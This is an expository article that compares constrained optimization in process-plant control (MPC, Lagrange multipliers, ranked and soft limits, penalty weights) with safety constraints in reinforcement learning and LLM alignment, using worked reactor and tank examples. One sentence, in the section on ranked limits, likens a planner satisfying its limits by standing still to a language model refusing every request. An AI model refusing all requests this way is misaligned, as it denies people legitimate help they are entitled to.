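# Constrained optimization in the process industries and safety constraints in reinforcement learning

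## How plants and learning systems state a constrained problem

Constrained optimization means finding the choice that scores best on an objective while meeting a set of conditions. In the process industries, which include oil refining, petrochemicals and ammonia production, the objective is usually profit, and the conditions are maximum temperatures and pressures, minimum product purity and limits on flow. Engineers have used computers to solve such problems for running equipment since the 1970s. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behavior by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers also impose limits there, because some errors are unacceptable no matter how much reward they bring. The engineers and researchers write nearly the same mathematical problem under different names, but they differ a good deal in what they know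 about it.

### The layers of a plant

Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, describe a typical control hierarchy for a large plant: a plant-wide optimizer runs every day, an optimizer for each unit every hour, a constraint controller every minute, and basic controllers every second. The upper part is real-time optimization (RTO), which computes the economically best steady operating point. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, writes its objective as the cost of feed plus the cost of energy minus the value of the products. RTO passes its answer down as setpoints, which are target values for chosen quantities. Model predictive control (MPC) then moves the plant toward those targets. At each step, it predicts the plant's response over a future horizon, optimizes a sequence of moves subject to the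 limits, and applies only the first move. It repeats this at the next step with new measurements. Some of its moves go straight to valves, but most are new setpoints for the basic controllers, which hold each level, flow, temperature or pressure near its target.

Most controllers in the chemical industry are of a basic type called PID, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025). A PID controller computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The simulated plant in *OperAItor* (2026) has eight controllers that use only the first two terms, each with a single task. For example, one holds reactor temperature by adjusting the jacket heating, and another holds reactor pressure by venting hydrogen.

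The division of labor works only if each layer is much slower than the one below it. Skogestad recommends response times that differ by a factor of 4 to 10. After four time constants, a simple first-order loop has covered 98.2% of the distance to its new setpoint, so the lower layer has nearly settled before the next change arrives from above. However, Skogestad observes that industrial plants usually have no optimization layer, so people choose the targets by hand or engineers build the economics into the control logic.

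Limits matter because the most profitable operating points tend to be near them. Qin and Badgwell summarize a 1978 paper by Richalet and colleagues, who built one of the first MPC systems and argued that steadier control earns money mainly by letting the operator move a setpoint closer to a limit without crossing it. For one refinery column, the reported benefit was 150,000 dollars a year, from a larger flow of the light product.

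### Objective, model equations and limits

The general problem has three parts:

$$\max_x \; f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x) = 0, \quad g(x) \le 0$$

Here x contains the quantities that describe an operating point (flows, temperatures, compositions), and f is the objective. The equalities h(x) = 0 are the model equations for mass and energy balances, equilibrium relations and reaction rates. The inequalities g(x) ≤ 0 are the limits. In *Challenges and Research Issues for Product and Process Design Optimization*, Biegler and Grossmann state the problem in much the same way but minimize a cost, which is equivalent when the sign of f is reversed.

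A plant cannot violate an equality such as a mass balance, but it can violate an inequality such as a temperature limit, which is why the limit has to be written down. If x has n entries and m independent equations link them, n − m quantities remain free, and the limits then rule out some of their possible values. Operators will relax some limits before others, although they all have equal status in the formula.

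A limit is active when it holds with equality at the optimum and so affects the solution. According to Qin and Badgwell, it is well known that the best economic operating point often lies where several limits meet. *Real-Time optimization as a feedback control problem* (Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad, 2022) gives the purity of the most valuable product as a limit that is always active, because a plant that exceeds the specification gives product away for nothing. There cannot be more active limits than free quantities. Even so, ten limits allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations in principle, and the active combination can change when the feed or prices change. Engineers rule out most combinations by common sense (a variable cannot be at its maximum and minimum at once) or find the relevant ones by optimizing a model offline.

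### A small example, solved exactly

Let x be the load on a reactor, in some convenient unit, and let 10x − x² be the profit. The reactor reaches its temperature ceiling at a load of 3, so the problem is

$$\max_x \; 10x - x^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le 3$$

Without the limit, profit would peak at 25 when x = 5, where its slope, 10 − 2x, is zero. The limit excludes that load. Since profit rises until x = 5, the best permitted load is 3, where profit is 30 − 9 = 21 and the limit is active.

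The Lagrange multiplier puts a price on that limit. To find it, subtract from the objective a charge of λ for each unit by which x exceeds 3:

$$L(x, \lambda) = 10x - x^2 - \lambda (x - 3)$$

Four conditions must hold at the optimum. The load does not exceed the limit (x ≤ 3), the multiplier is not negative (λ ≥ 0), the slope of L with respect to x is zero (10 − 2x − λ = 0), and the product λ(x − 3) is zero. The last condition means that λ is zero whenever the load is below the limit. If λ were zero, the slope condition would give x = 5, which exceeds the limit. The limit must therefore be active, so x = 3 and the slope condition gives λ = 4.

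These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. Boyd and Vandenberghe show in *Convex Optimization* that any point satisfying them is optimal if the problem is convex. The example is convex because its profit curve bends downward everywhere and its limit is linear. Plant models are seldom convex, so a solver may stop at a point that is only the best among those nearby.

What does the 4 mean? It is the gain in the objective per unit by which the limit is looser, which is why economists call it a shadow price. Raise the ceiling from 3 to 3.1 and the best profit becomes 31 − 9.61 = 21.39, a gain of 0.39 against the 0.4 that the multiplier predicts. The prediction is a slope, so it holds only for small changes. Raising the ceiling a full unit, to 4, gains 3 and not 4, because the multiplier itself falls as the limit loosens (it equals 10 − 2b for a ceiling at b) and reaches zero at 5. Beyond that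 a higher ceiling is worth nothing. In the other direction the multiplier underestimates: a ceiling of 2 costs 5. (The gap between the free optimum and the constrained one, 25 − 21, also happens to be 4, but that is a coincidence of the numbers.)

The multiplier also has units. Suppose each unit of load heats the reactor by 20 degrees. If the engineer states the same ceiling in degrees, the multiplier changes from 4 per unit of load to 4/20 = 0.2 per degree, although the reactor is the same. The engineer therefore needs to know what one unit of the limit amounts to before taking a large multiplier as a sign that the limit greatly reduces performance.

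Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad show that operating a plant slightly inside an active limit loses, to a first approximation, the multiplier times the distance from the limit. Holding the load at 2.9 should therefore lose about 0.4 (the exact figure is 0.41). Limits with large multipliers need tighter control than limits with small ones.

An engineer who knows that the temperature limit will be active does not need a numerical optimizer for this reactor. A controller that holds the measured temperature at its limit reaches x = 3 without the profit formula or an accurate model of how load heats the reactor. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad trace this method back to at least 1970. It requires a sensor for the constrained quantity, which they write is typically available in plants.

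### The constrained Markov decision process

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts on an environment. At each step t, the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward r_t, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters θ. The return J(π) is the expected sum of rewards over a run, with the reward at each later step discounted by another factor of γ, a number below 1.

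Limits enter through a second stream of numbers. Alongside the reward, each step yields a cost c_t, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the two apart: reward measures how well the task is going, cost measures how far the agent uses up or violates a constraint. (The word is a trap for anyone coming from process engineering, where cost is money and belongs in the objective.) The expected discounted sum of costs is the cost return, and the cost limit d is the most it may reach. Together these make a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, a paper on a training algorithm for such problems, define it in the standard way:

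$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_{i,t}\right] \le d_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, m$$

A policy is feasible if it meets all m cost limits. The standard reference for the framework is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Its publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as minimizing delays and maximizing throughput. The book is not specifically about safety.

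Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argues for keeping costs separate from the reward rather than subtracting them and maximizing the difference, partly because a system is safe enough once its cost falls below some threshold. Reducing the cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer. A cost limit is a natural way to express that threshold, and a weighted sum of objectives has no standard equivalent.

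A CMDP limits expected cost, however, which is weaker than a ceiling in a plant. The reactor can be written as a one-step problem in which the action is the load x, the reward is 10x − x², and the cost is 1 if the load exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. With a cost limit of 0.1, the best policy chooses a load of 3 with probability 0.9 and a load of 5 with probability 0.1, for an expected reward of 0.9 × 21 + 0.1 × 25 = 21.4. This policy is feasible, but it overheats the reactor in one run out of ten on average. Only a cost limit of zero restores the ceiling and the reward of 21. Achiam mentions other constraints that fit the framework, including a bound on the probability of a high total cost, a bound on the average of the worst outcomes, and a separate limit for every state.

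If the cost is the load itself and the cost limit is 3, the best policy is simply to choose a load of 3, and the two vocabularies line up:

| Process engineering | Reinforcement learning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision x | Policy parameters θ | The load |
| Limit, g(x) ≤ 0 | Cost limit, J_c(π) ≤ d | Load at most 3 |
| Shadow price | Lagrange multiplier λ | 4 |
| Plant | Environment | The reactor |

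The table has no row for the model equations. Their nearest counterpart is the rule by which the environment moves from one state to the next, but a learning system often has only samples of what happened, not a formula for that rule. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the dynamics as an unknown function plus noise and requires the policy to meet its cost limit under the true dynamics. A policy that is feasible in a model can therefore be infeasible in the environment, much as a plant can run hotter than its model predicts.

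### Where the costs come from

In much research a simulator supplies the cost, for instance as a flag that is 1 whenever a robot touches an obstacle. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) assumes that the environment provides task-specific costs. On real equipment a sensor could supply the cost, as a thermometer would for the reactor. The third source is a learned cost model, a function fitted to data or human judgments. Safe RLHF, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes, fits a cost model to people's judgments of which language-model answers are more harmful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) also trains a policy against a cost inferred from preferences.

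Process engineers usually know their constraint functions and can measure the result. Their models can be wrong, and Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad list this mismatch between model and plant, along with the expense of building models, among the reasons why real-time optimization (RTO) is less common than its promise would suggest. But an engineer whose model is wrong about how load heats the reactor can still read the temperature afterwards and correct the load. With a learned cost model for harmful text, nobody can write down the true constraint function, and training keeps only the model's own output below the limit. Achiam reports the objection that constrained learning may only move the problem of specifying safe behavior from the reward to the cost, and answers that the techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. This provides a cost function, but no direct measurement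 of harm to check it against. This raises the question of which of the engineers' methods still work when the constraint function is unknown and the result cannot be measured directly.

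## Stating each limit and deciding which may give way

An engineer who writes down the limits for a unit also has to decide what the controller should do when it cannot meet them all. The reactor in the previous section reaches its temperature ceiling at a load of 3. If a delivery contract requires a load of at least 4, no load satisfies both limits, and the problem is infeasible. Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues (2001), in *Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling*, list disturbances, operator intervention, modeling errors and equipment failures as the usual causes in a running plant. When the problem is infeasible, the optimizer has no solution to return, but the controller must still set the valve positions for the next minute.

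### Which limits can move

Afonso and Galvão, in *Infeasibility Handling in Constrained MPC*, separate physical limits from operating limits. A valve cannot open past 100% or close past 0%, whatever the controller commands. An operating limit might keep a reactor within a temperature range that favors the reaction that makes the valuable product. The operator can widen that range if holding it would endanger the plant.

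Vada and colleagues classify limits by when they can give way. A non-relaxable limit never does. A relaxable hard limit gives way only when the controller cannot meet the whole set of hard limits. A soft limit can give way at any time, but the objective includes a penalty for violating it, so the controller does so only if it gains more elsewhere in the objective. A preferred level in a storage tank could reasonably be a soft limit, since brief departures do little harm. One quantity can have two kinds of limit. In the distillation column that Vada and colleagues simulate, the vapor temperature at the top must stay between 106 and 108 °C, and should stay between 106.5 and 107.5 °C if possible.

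All the controllers that Qin and Badgwell surveyed allow hard limits on valve positions and other quantities that the controller sets itself, because it can always keep these within bounds. Temperatures and compositions may exceed their limits when a disturbance is too large for the valves to correct, so nearly all the products used soft limits for these measured outputs when calculating control moves. A hard output limit can even make the control loop unstable if the output initially moves the wrong way, because the controller may make larger and larger moves to cancel that initial response.

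### How industry came to rank its limits

Engineers at Shell Oil first applied their version of MPC in 1973. It handled limits with improvised additions, such as an extra equation that pushed a valve back when it neared its limit. In 1983 they presented QDMC, which states the control problem as a quadratic program, with a quadratic objective to minimize and linear limits to satisfy. With a linear plant model this problem is convex, so standard software finds the optimum. Shell reported good results on problems with as many as 12 inputs and 12 outputs.

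QDMC could enforce hard limits, but Qin and Badgwell write that it offered no clear way to recover when no solution existed. Softening every limit guarantees a solution. Their first objection to this is that every limit then gives way to some extent, although some should never do so. The reactor shows the effect. Leave profit aside, and let the controller minimize squared violations, with a weight w on the temperature ceiling:

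$$\min_x \; w\,(x-3)^2 + (4-x)^2$$

With w = 1 the best load is 3.5, which breaks both limits by 0.5. With w = 9 it is 3.1, and with w = 99 it is 3.01. No finite weight brings the load down to 3. (A penalty proportional to the violation, without the square, can do so, and the next section explains how large its weight must be.)

Qin and Badgwell also object that weights are hard to choose on a large unit. A single objective has to combine deviations from setpoints, violations of soft limits, the size of valve moves and departures from the most economical valve positions. Engineers struggle to translate their requirements into one consistent set of weights, and some terms conflict. For example, moving the valves toward their economical positions may make a soft-limit violation worse. Very unequal weights can also make the calculation numerically unreliable.

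These problems led to a generation of controllers that rank limits. Setpoint sold one called IDCOM-M, which a 1988 paper described, and Adersa sold a nearly identical one called HIECON. When the limits can't all be met, both controllers drop the lowest-ranked ones first. They also optimize in two stages, first bringing the outputs as close as possible to their targets and then using any remaining freedom to improve the valve positions, so nobody has to choose how to weight the two aims against each other.

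Ranks also help when instruments fail. In a simulation of a catalytic cracker, the loss of an oxygen analyzer left the IDCOM-M controller with two temperatures that responded to the valves in almost the same way. Controlling them independently would have required violent moves, so the controller kept controlling the temperature with the higher preset priority and stopped controlling the other. When this safeguard was switched off, the same failure led to erratic moves.

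### The smallest violations, in order of rank

A controller that drops a limit entirely has nothing left to hold the variable near it. A temperature that needed to exceed its limit by half a degree might exceed it by ten. Vada and colleagues keep every limit and compute the smallest violations that make the problem solvable. They write the relaxable limits as

$$G u \le g(s) + z, \qquad z \ge 0$$

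Here u contains the planned valve moves, s is the plant's current state, and z contains the slack variables, which measure how far each relaxable limit is relaxed. Limits that cannot be relaxed have no slack variables.

The entries of z are in order of rank, and the controller looks for the lexicographic minimum. It chooses the candidate with the smaller first entry, compares the second entries only if the first are equal, and so on. Vada and colleagues give the example that (0.10, 0.01, 10000) is smaller than (0.10, 0.011, 0), so a reduction of 0.001 in the second entry outweighs a violation of 10,000 in the third. If the reactor's temperature ceiling ranks above its delivery contract, the controller chooses a load of 3, with slacks (0, 1), over a load of 3.01, with slacks (0.01, 0.99).

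One way to find this lexicographic minimum is to minimize the first slack, fix it at that value, minimize the second, and continue down the list. With many ranks, this takes many optimizations at every control step. Vada and colleagues instead solve one linear program that minimizes a weighted sum of the slacks, with weights computed in advance so that the answer always equals the lexicographic minimum. The controller then solves its usual quadratic program with the relaxed limits.

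These weights depend on how much one violation falls when another rises. Suppose that exceeding a temperature limit by one degree would avoid 50 units of violation of a lower-ranked limit. With weights of 10 and 1, the extra degree adds 10 to the weighted sum of violations and removes 50, so the linear program's solution exceeds the temperature limit. The weight on temperature has to be greater than 50 to preserve the ranking. Since this ratio varies with the state of the plant, the algorithm divides the possible states into regions, derives linear conditions on the weights from each region, and finds weights that satisfy all of them.

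Vada and colleagues tested the method on a model of the top section of a fractionator, the column that separates gasoline and diesel from the output of a catalytic cracker. The model has four temperatures and five valve positions, and the controller acts every 30 seconds. These are the relaxable limits:

| Rank | Limit | Normal value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top vapor temperature at most 107.5 °C | 107 °C |
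| 2 | Middle vapor temperature at most 219.5 °C | 219 °C |
| 3 | Top vapor temperature at least 106.5 °C | 107 °C |
| 4 | Middle vapor temperature at least 218.5 °C | 219 °C |
| 5 | Top reflux valve at most 5% | 0% |
| 6 | Top pump-around valve at most 55% | 50% |
| 7 | Middle pump-around valve at most 55% | 50% |
| 8 | Top pump-around tee valve at most 67% | 62.3% |
| 9 | Middle pump-around tee valve at most 75% | 67.9% |

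Prices explain much of the order. The two upper temperature limits concern product quality, and gasoline is worth more than diesel, so the gasoline limit comes first. The two lower limits keep a valuable product out of a less valuable one. The valve at rank 5 comes before the other valves because a high production rate matters more than saving energy.

Each limit applies at every step of the prediction, so the four temperature limits over 40 steps and the five valve limits over 5 steps make 185 ranked limits. Computing their weights took 76 minutes on a 450 MHz PC, but this happens before the controller goes into service. All but six of the weights stayed at their minimum of 1, and the largest was 113.9. If an engineer instead guessed the weights, using a factor of ten between successive ranks in the table, the first and last weights would differ by a factor of 10⁸.

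The test disturbance lowered the top vapor temperature by 1 °C and raised the middle one by 2 °C, which took both to their absolute bounds. Four of the 185 limits gave way in the first calculation: one at rank 2, one at rank 3 and two at rank 9. Thirty seconds later only one limit, at rank 9, gave way, and after a minute the controller met them all. The response was the same when Vada and colleagues looked only 5 steps ahead for the temperatures. This left 45 limits and took less than a minute to prepare, but their guarantee of stability doesn't hold with that short horizon.

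The guarantee assumes that the model is correct. If limits late in the prediction also rank above the same limits early in it, all violations disappear in finite time. The simulation shows that the calculation is practical for a problem of realistic size, but it used a linear model and only this disturbance, so it gives little evidence about a plant that differs from its model. Strict ranking also allows a huge violation at rank 2 to avoid a tiny one at rank 1, which few operators would accept. Vada and colleagues suggest using strict ranking only for the most important relaxable limits, such as shutdown and alarm limits, and soft penalties for the rest.

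### Recovering soon or recovering gently

The controller must also distribute a violation over time. The minimal-time approach, which Afonso and Galvão describe, restores feasibility as early as possible. If the full problem has no solution, the controller removes the limits on the state, solves again, and finds the time after which the resulting plan meets all of them. It then imposes the limits from one step earlier at a time until the problem becomes infeasible, and uses the last feasible plan.

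The drawback is that nothing limits the violations before that time. Suppose a temperature is 6 degrees too high and the controller can choose between two plans. The violations over successive steps are 6, 9 and 0 degrees in the first plan, and 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0 in the second. Under the minimal-time approach, the controller chooses the first plan, which peaks at 9. A soft limit with a squared penalty leads to the second, because its squares add up to 57 instead of 117. Scokaert and Rawlings proposed a compromise in 1999 that minimizes the recovery time first and then chooses the lowest peak among the fastest plans.

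A penalty on only the peak violation is the same for a plan with violations of 6, 4, 2 and 1 as for one that stays at 6 throughout. Løvaas, Seron and Goodwin report in *Robust Output-Feedback MPC with Soft State Constraints* that Scokaert and Rawlings found peak penalties hard to tune and sometimes poor in performance, and instead penalized the violations at all steps. Afonso and Galvão compared the minimal-time approach with this kind of soft limit on a simulated vehicle that started at position 1.5, beyond its limit of 0.5. The minimal-time approach met all the limits sooner. Reducing the penalty weights brought the soft-limit result closer to the result with no limits.

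### An average, a probability or every state

The plant limits above apply separately at each predicted step, whereas a CMDP limits only the expected total cost of a run, or episode. Suppose the cost limit is 25. A policy that incurs no cost in 99% of episodes and 2,500 in the remaining 1% is feasible, because its mean cost is 0.01 × 2,500 = 25. A policy that incurs exactly 25 in every episode is also feasible. The two policies have the same mean cost, but if cost measures damage, the first causes rare disasters and the second causes minor harm in every episode.

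A probabilistic limit can. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the state to remain in a safe set C throughout the episode with at least a given probability:

$$\mathbb{P}(s_t \in C \text{ for all } t) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Suppose that any cost above zero means that the system left the safe set. With δ = 0.01, the policy with rare disasters just passes, and the policy with constant minor harm fails. The size of the disasters makes no difference. (Process engineers also use probabilistic limits and often enforce them by back-off, a deliberate tightening that a later section explains.)

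Mestres and colleagues show that a suitable limit on cumulative cost can imply the probabilistic limit, but that the two are not equivalent. Suppose each step outside the safe set has a cost of 1. The expected cost is then the expected number of such steps, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one. Keeping the expected cost at or below 0.01 therefore keeps the probability of leaving the safe set at or below 0.01. However, a policy that takes 100 steps outside the safe set in 1% of episodes, and none in the other episodes, meets the probabilistic limit but has an expected cost of 1, which exceeds the cost limit of 0.01.

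A state-wise limit applies at every step of every episode, like a temperature ceiling in a plant. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, write it as h(s_t) ≤ 0 for all t. Both policies in the example violate this limit. According to *MDPO* (2026), on dexterous control, a state-wise limit also guarantees the cumulative one if the ceiling on the cost at each step is at most (1 − γ) times the cumulative cost limit. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a cumulative cost limit of 25, that ceiling is 0.25, since a cost of 0.25 at every step adds up to 0.25/0.01 = 25. With a higher ceiling, a policy may meet the state-wise limit but exceed the cumulative one. A policy that incurs a cost of 20 in one step and nothing afterwards meets the cumulative limit but exceeds the state-wise one.

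### States from which failure can still be avoided

Even a limit on every state can take effect too late to prevent a violation. For example, a tank overflows at 10 meters. Its level is 9 meters and rising by 0.5 meters per minute, and the controller can reduce the rate of rise by at most 0.1 meters per minute each minute. Stopping the rise takes at least five minutes, in which the level would climb another 1.25 meters, to 10.25. No controller can prevent the overflow, even though the level is still within its limit.

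Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, define the viability kernel as the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure for all time. For a tank with level ℓ and rate of rise r, it contains the states with

$$\ell + 5r^2 \le 10$$

because the level gains r²/(2 × 0.1) = 5r² before it stops rising. At 0.5 meters per minute, the highest level in the kernel is 8.75 meters. A system that leaves the kernel fails within a finite time, whatever it does next. A rule that forbids only the failure states therefore becomes impossible to obey at some point, and the controller has to stay inside the kernel instead.

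*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the safe set, where the limits hold now, from a policy's feasible set, where they continue to hold if the system follows that policy. The feasible set is never larger than the viability kernel, which contains every state from which at least one policy can keep the system within its limits. It may be smaller, because a policy may fail from states where a better one would succeed.

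In MPC the same problem arises because the controller plans only a limited time ahead. With a two-minute horizon, the tank's controller predicts levels of 9.45 and 9.8 meters under the strongest throttling, both within the limit. A minute later its horizon includes the third minute, when the level will be 10.05 meters, and the optimization problem has no solution. The design lacks recursive feasibility, the property that a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next.

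Engineers obtain this property with a terminal constraint, which requires each plan to end in a set of states where the controller can keep the plant without breaking a limit. At the next step, the controller can drop the first move of its old plan and add a final move that keeps the plant in the set, so it has at least one valid plan. For the tank, the terminal constraint would reject a plan that ends at 9.8 meters with the level still rising by 0.3 meters per minute. This guarantee depends on the plant behaving as the model predicts. A disturbance can still make the problem infeasible, so a controller with a terminal constraint also needs ranked or soft limits.

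A learning system has no formula for the kernel and has to estimate it. Li and colleagues train a network to predict the worst value that h will reach if the system acts as safely as possible from now on:

$$V(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t)$$

If h is the level minus 10, the tank at 9 meters has V = 0.25, and a positive V means failure is unavoidable. The network can learn from single steps because the worst value over a trajectory is either the present one or the worst one still to come. Where V is zero or less, the policy maximizes reward among the actions that keep V at zero or less. Where V is positive, it tries to minimize the worst violation. In simulations of quadrotors and an F-16, the method achieved the best or nearly the best task performance and had a low rate of wrongly judging states safe. Its limit is hard in the formulation, but an error in the learned V can let the policy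 leave the kernel. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also imposes its limits at every step.

In a random environment, there may be no state from which a policy can rule out failure. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires an agent to reach its goal while avoiding unsafe states with at least a set probability. Its certificates identify the states from which the agent can do this.

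### When a learning system cannot meet every limit

Convergence proofs for constrained reinforcement learning commonly assume a strictly feasible policy, meaning one that meets every limit with room to spare. The reactor with contradictory limits has no such policy. Many methods raise a limit's Lagrange multiplier for as long as the policy violates that limit. In this reactor, both multipliers rise forever, and the load settles at 3.5, halfway between the ceiling and the contract. Nobody specified this compromise, which is the same one that equal squared penalties would give.

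Mestres and colleagues make a related assumption. Their algorithm chooses each policy update by solving a small optimization problem, and their bound on violations during training assumes that this problem always has a solution. When it has none, the algorithm ignores the reward for that update and moves in the direction that reduces the violation. This is a sensible fallback for one limit, but when two limits conflict, someone has to decide which violation to reduce. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) treats several limits together, but its relaxed setting allows the policy to violate each by up to the same small amount ε, regardless of the limit's importance.

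A learning system may also fail to find a feasible policy that exists. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested five constrained learning algorithms on planning and scheduling problems, several of them from the process industries, and computed the optimum with a conventional solver. In a blending problem, the solver earned a reward of 1,800 and met every limit, while all five algorithms earned about zero and had constraint-violation costs of at least 190. In a production scheduling problem, the solver earned 364, while the algorithms had negative rewards and costs between 71 and 84. Without the solver's results, a researcher might have concluded that the limits were contradictory.

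The scheduling problem also adds different kinds of violation into one total. Exceeding an inventory bound and starting a task without the necessary equipment both increase it. An algorithm that receives only this total cannot give one limit priority over another.

Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, rank limits when training a policy. They build on a result about the augmented Lagrangian method, which combines multipliers with squared penalties. When the limits in a convex problem contradict each other, this method shifts them by the smallest total amount that makes them compatible. For the reactor, this again gives 3.5. They use separate penalties for two groups of limits and let the ratio between the penalties grow without bound during training. In the convex case, if the more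 important group is feasible, their method meets those limits exactly, then minimizes the violation of the other group, and only then imitates the expert as closely as it can.

Their experiment trains a simulated car to imitate a driver. One limit caps total acceleration, and the other requires enough braking to stop before a pedestrian, who may appear too close for the car to obey both. The driver hit the pedestrian in 18% of cases. The trained car hit the pedestrian in 31% of cases when it had only the acceleration limit, and in 14% when both limits carried equal penalties. When the braking limit ranked above the acceleration limit, there were no collisions. The convex theory does not strictly cover this result, because the policy is a neural network.

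*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) describes TierCEM, which adds ranked limits to a planner that samples many possible action sequences, keeps the best and samples again near them. TierCEM first discards the sequences that violate the top-ranked limit, then those that violate the next, and so on down the list. If a limit would eliminate all the remaining sequences, the planner keeps those that violate it least.

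In one test, an agent could reach its goal only by leaving its lane or crossing a forbidden area. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues ran 20 trials with each limit ranked as the more important. TierCEM always reached the goal and never violated the more important limit. With equal weights on both limits, the planner also always reached the goal, but it violated the more important limit in all 20 trials under one ranking and in 11 under the other. Separately tuned weights matched TierCEM, but the researchers had to swap them whenever they reversed the ranking. A fourth method, which looks for feasible sequences before it considers the task, obeyed both limits in every trial but never reached the goal.

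TierCEM succeeds there because it ranks progress toward the goal above both limits. When Roldan Sanchez and colleagues ranked progress last, TierCEM could also satisfy the limits by standing still, much as a language model could by refusing every request. A designer who ranks limits has to decide which of them, if any, may give way to the task.

Much work on language models still uses a single average. Safe RLHF, for example, limits the expected learned cost over prompts and answers. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) starts from a threshold on the cost of the model's outputs and explains that many methods relax this to a limit on the expected cost to make training practical. The learned cost in this framework can be negative, so very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If 90% of answers have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 9, the mean is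 zero, and the model meets a limit of zero.

Some newer methods require more than a satisfactory average in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains against a pessimistic version of the cost limit and then tests the finished model against an upper confidence bound, which makes the model less likely to pass because of a lucky sample. The confidence refers to the test result and is not the probability that any given answer is harmless. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* mentions another method, RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs and not just its mean.

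When there are several safety rules, developers again have to consider which should take priority. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) divides human preferences into objectives to maximize and constraints, each with its own learned reward model. Ranking requires separate models, because a developer cannot put one kind of harm above another if a single cost model has merged them. But the paper's formulation does not rank the constraints.

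Adding a strict order would make the accuracy of the top-ranked model especially important. TierCEM did respond to changes of rank when it used learned predictions of whether a robot would violate its limits, but in a lexicographic ranking, a false alarm of 0.001 from the first cost model outweighs any violation the others detect, however large.

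## Choosing a fixed penalty weight

A controller can violate a soft limit at any time, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022) notes that most MPC implementations relax limits on the plant's state this way, with slack variables and a penalty on them in the objective. The engineer chooses the penalty's shape and weight. The shape determines whether any finite weight can enforce a limit exactly, and how large the weight must be depends on the objective and the limit.

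### Quadratic and absolute-value penalties

In the reactor example, profit is 10x − x² and the load x should not exceed 3. Let v be the violation, which equals x − 3 above the ceiling and zero below it. With a quadratic penalty of weight w, the problem becomes

$$\max_x \; 10x - x^2 - \frac{w}{2} v^2$$

Just above the ceiling, where x = 3 + v, profit rises at a rate of 10 − 2x = 4 − 2v per unit of load, and the penalty rises at a rate of wv. The best load is the one at which these rates are equal:

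$$4 - 2v = wv \quad \Rightarrow \quad v = \frac{4}{2 + w}$$

The violation is 0.33 at w = 10 and 0.039 at w = 100. No finite weight brings it to zero, because the penalty has zero slope at the ceiling while profit is still rising there by 4 per unit, so going slightly over always adds more profit than penalty.

An absolute-value penalty (also called an l1 penalty, after the norm that adds up absolute values) subtracts ρv from the objective, so each unit of violation is penalized at the same rate, ρ. At ρ = 3, raising the load improves the penalized objective until the marginal gain, 4 − 2v, has fallen to 3, which leaves a violation of 0.5. At ρ = 5, the penalty exceeds the gain from the start, so the best load is exactly 3. The threshold weight for eliminating the violation is 4, the Lagrange multiplier of the limit. This kind of penalty is called exact because its optimum is the constrained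 optimum when the weight is above a finite value.

Machine learning often uses a third formula that resembles the second. It subtracts c(x − 3) from the objective even when the load is below the ceiling, so each unit of load below 3 adds c to the objective. The formula then selects a load of 5 − c/2, which equals the correct load of 3 only when c is 4. The table gives the load that each formula selects if the load cannot be negative.

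| Weight | Quadratic | Absolute-value | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.80 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 3 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 3 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.04 | 3 | 0 |

### When a finite weight is enough

The threshold follows from a short chain of inequalities. For any load x and any weight ρ of at least 4,

$$10x - x^2 - \rho v \;\le\; 10x - x^2 - 4v \;\le\; 10x - x^2 - 4(x - 3) \;=\; 21 - (x-3)^2 \;\le\; 21$$

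The first step holds because ρ is at least 4, and the second because v is never smaller than x − 3. A load of 3 gives the full 21, so no other load can do better.

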